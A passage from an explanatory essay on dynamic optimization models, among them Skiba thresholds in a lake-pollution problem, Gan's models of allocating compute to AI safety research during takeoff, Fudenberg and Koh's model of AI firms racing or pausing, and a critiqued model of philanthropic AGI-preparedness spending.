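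*From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat* (2015) maps how the answer changes with b and c. In one region, the same outcome is best from every starting point. In another, the best outcome depends on the starting point, and the manager is indifferent between outcomes at the boundary. In other cases, the best outcome also depends on the starting point, but the manager is never indifferent because the boundary has its own unique best path.

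As the cost of pollution falls, the lake goes through the same three stages as the stock of safety knowledge does when the stake falls. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) shows these stages in a version that adds a variable, M, for the phosphorus held in the sediment. If pollution is costly enough, the manager should always end with a clear lake. At a lower cost, the lake should end up clear or polluted depending on which side of a Skiba boundary it starts. At a still lower cost, the manager should always accept a polluted lake.

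With the second variable, the manager can also be indifferent between two paths that end at the same clear state, if the sediment holds a lot of phosphorus. One of them makes the lake clear quickly and then adjusts slowly. The choice between them is therefore only about timing. A safety planner could face such a choice too, but the order of events matters more when the population may not survive the transition.

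### Recent models of AI safety over time

The lab model by Gan, which divides computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, has a stock of safety knowledge but no S-shape. Two equations describe it. Knowledge S grows at the rate

σ(½ + ½√(s/s₀))

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety, s₀ is its starting value of 5 percent, and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half has square-root returns. The hazard at any moment is then multiplied by e^(−S), so each unit of knowledge removes the same proportion of the hazard that remains. Returns diminish at both steps. The first bit of dedicated compute is the most productive, and no threshold has to be crossed before the spending helps.

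Gan asks when to spend, using a model of an 18-month "takeoff period" that starts when AI systems can automate programming work on AI and ends when they outperform top human experts. With no extra safety compute, the probability of catastrophe over the period is 75 percent. A regulator can take compute from customers as long as the customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the period.

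| Safety rule, paid for by customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of compute throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% |
| One switch, from 25.8 to 5 percent | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, starting above one-third | 51.0% |

The best rules put safety work early, because knowledge gained sooner protects people for more of the period. Customers also lose less service when the lab diverts a percentage point of its compute early, because it has less compute then and its models are worse. Gan proves that under these conditions the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall over time, as long as neither share is at a limit.

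Reducing the probability from 75 to 51 percent roughly halves the total hazard. The figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Starting from 25 percent instead gives 13.8 percent. Gan also notes that the optimized rules are the best that a search from many starting points found within each class, "not certified global optima". That caution matters even without an S-shape in the safety technology, because compute growth, capability and hazard interact over the whole path.

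The result on timing also depends on the assumptions that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that learning is determined by the share of compute rather than the amount. If learning depended on the amount, growing computing power would give a reason to wait. With a threshold in the stock of knowledge, a planner would have a further reason to start early, since the stock would have to cross the threshold before most of the danger arrived. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses the same takeoff equations for competing labs and places three-quarters of the hazard in the last three months. In that model, three racing labs finish in 18 months, while a common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent.

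### A threshold in the gap between capability and safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does include a threshold, but it applies to the gap between how capable AI is and how capable it can safely be. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The hazard is zero while the leading firm is at or below the safe level. Above it, the hazard may jump at once and then rise with the gap.

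No one in this model can buy a higher safe level. The cost of safety is the profit that firms give up by slowing down. Suppose profits grow at rate α − β when both firms race together. Keeping exactly to the safe level is better for them than racing from that level if

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where the hazard is a constant rate equivalent to the changing one they would face. If racing raises profits by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the hazard must be at least 5 percent a year. Below this cut-off, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from the safe level is not, at least when strategies depend only on the current position. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, and at high hazards only restraint is.

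The firms' starting position also matters in the equilibrium with restraint. Two firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly above the safe level and race if they are far above it. A pause lasts until safety catches up. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a gap that took one year of racing to open takes another year to close, and both the danger and the lost profits continue while the firms wait. If the gap is large enough, the wait is not worthwhile. Firms in that position resemble a stock below Skiba's critical level, except that competing firms make the choice rather than a single planner.

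Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety spending could raise g, it would help sustain restraint as well as reduce the hazard directly, and a small increase near the cut-off could move firms from one equilibrium to another.

### Saving up for the steep part of the curve

Philanthropists who fund work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) face a timing problem of their own, because money they don't spend now earns interest. A 2022 model of this problem has a single funder build two stocks, research and influence over AI developers, which combine into a level of "preparedness", P. If AGI arrives, the probability that it goes well is

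1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

where l sets the steepness and P₀ the midpoint. This is the logistic function from the example, applied to accumulated preparedness instead of current spending. Spending itself has diminishing returns, since research grows with yearly spending raised to the power 0.3. Paying double in half the years would therefore produce 38 percent less research than paying steadily, so the S-shape gives no reason to alternate.

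An S-shaped return curve makes the spending schedule depend on the funder's wealth. A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a poorer one saves to reach it later. If even a lifetime of spending would leave the funder on the flat part, a steadier pace is better. Across a range of assumptions about AGI's arrival and difficulty, the optimal spending rate in the model is between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year, compared with actual spending of at most about 3 percent.

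A reviewer then found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned spending after a "fire alarm", a late warning that AGI is close. The model gives this spending a different exponent from earlier spending (0.05 for research), so the relative value of the two depends on the unit of money. Measuring in dollars instead of millions of dollars makes late research spending look about 32 times less valuable relative to early spending. The modelers accepted the correction and proposed using the same exponent in both periods with a multiplier. They added that their main results assume no spending after the alarm, so this error doesn't affect those results, though the others still could.

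The reviewer also pointed out that the model assumes one funder controls all the money and nobody else reacts. The modelers acknowledge that their numerical method doesn't always find the best schedule, because it can stop at a local optimum.
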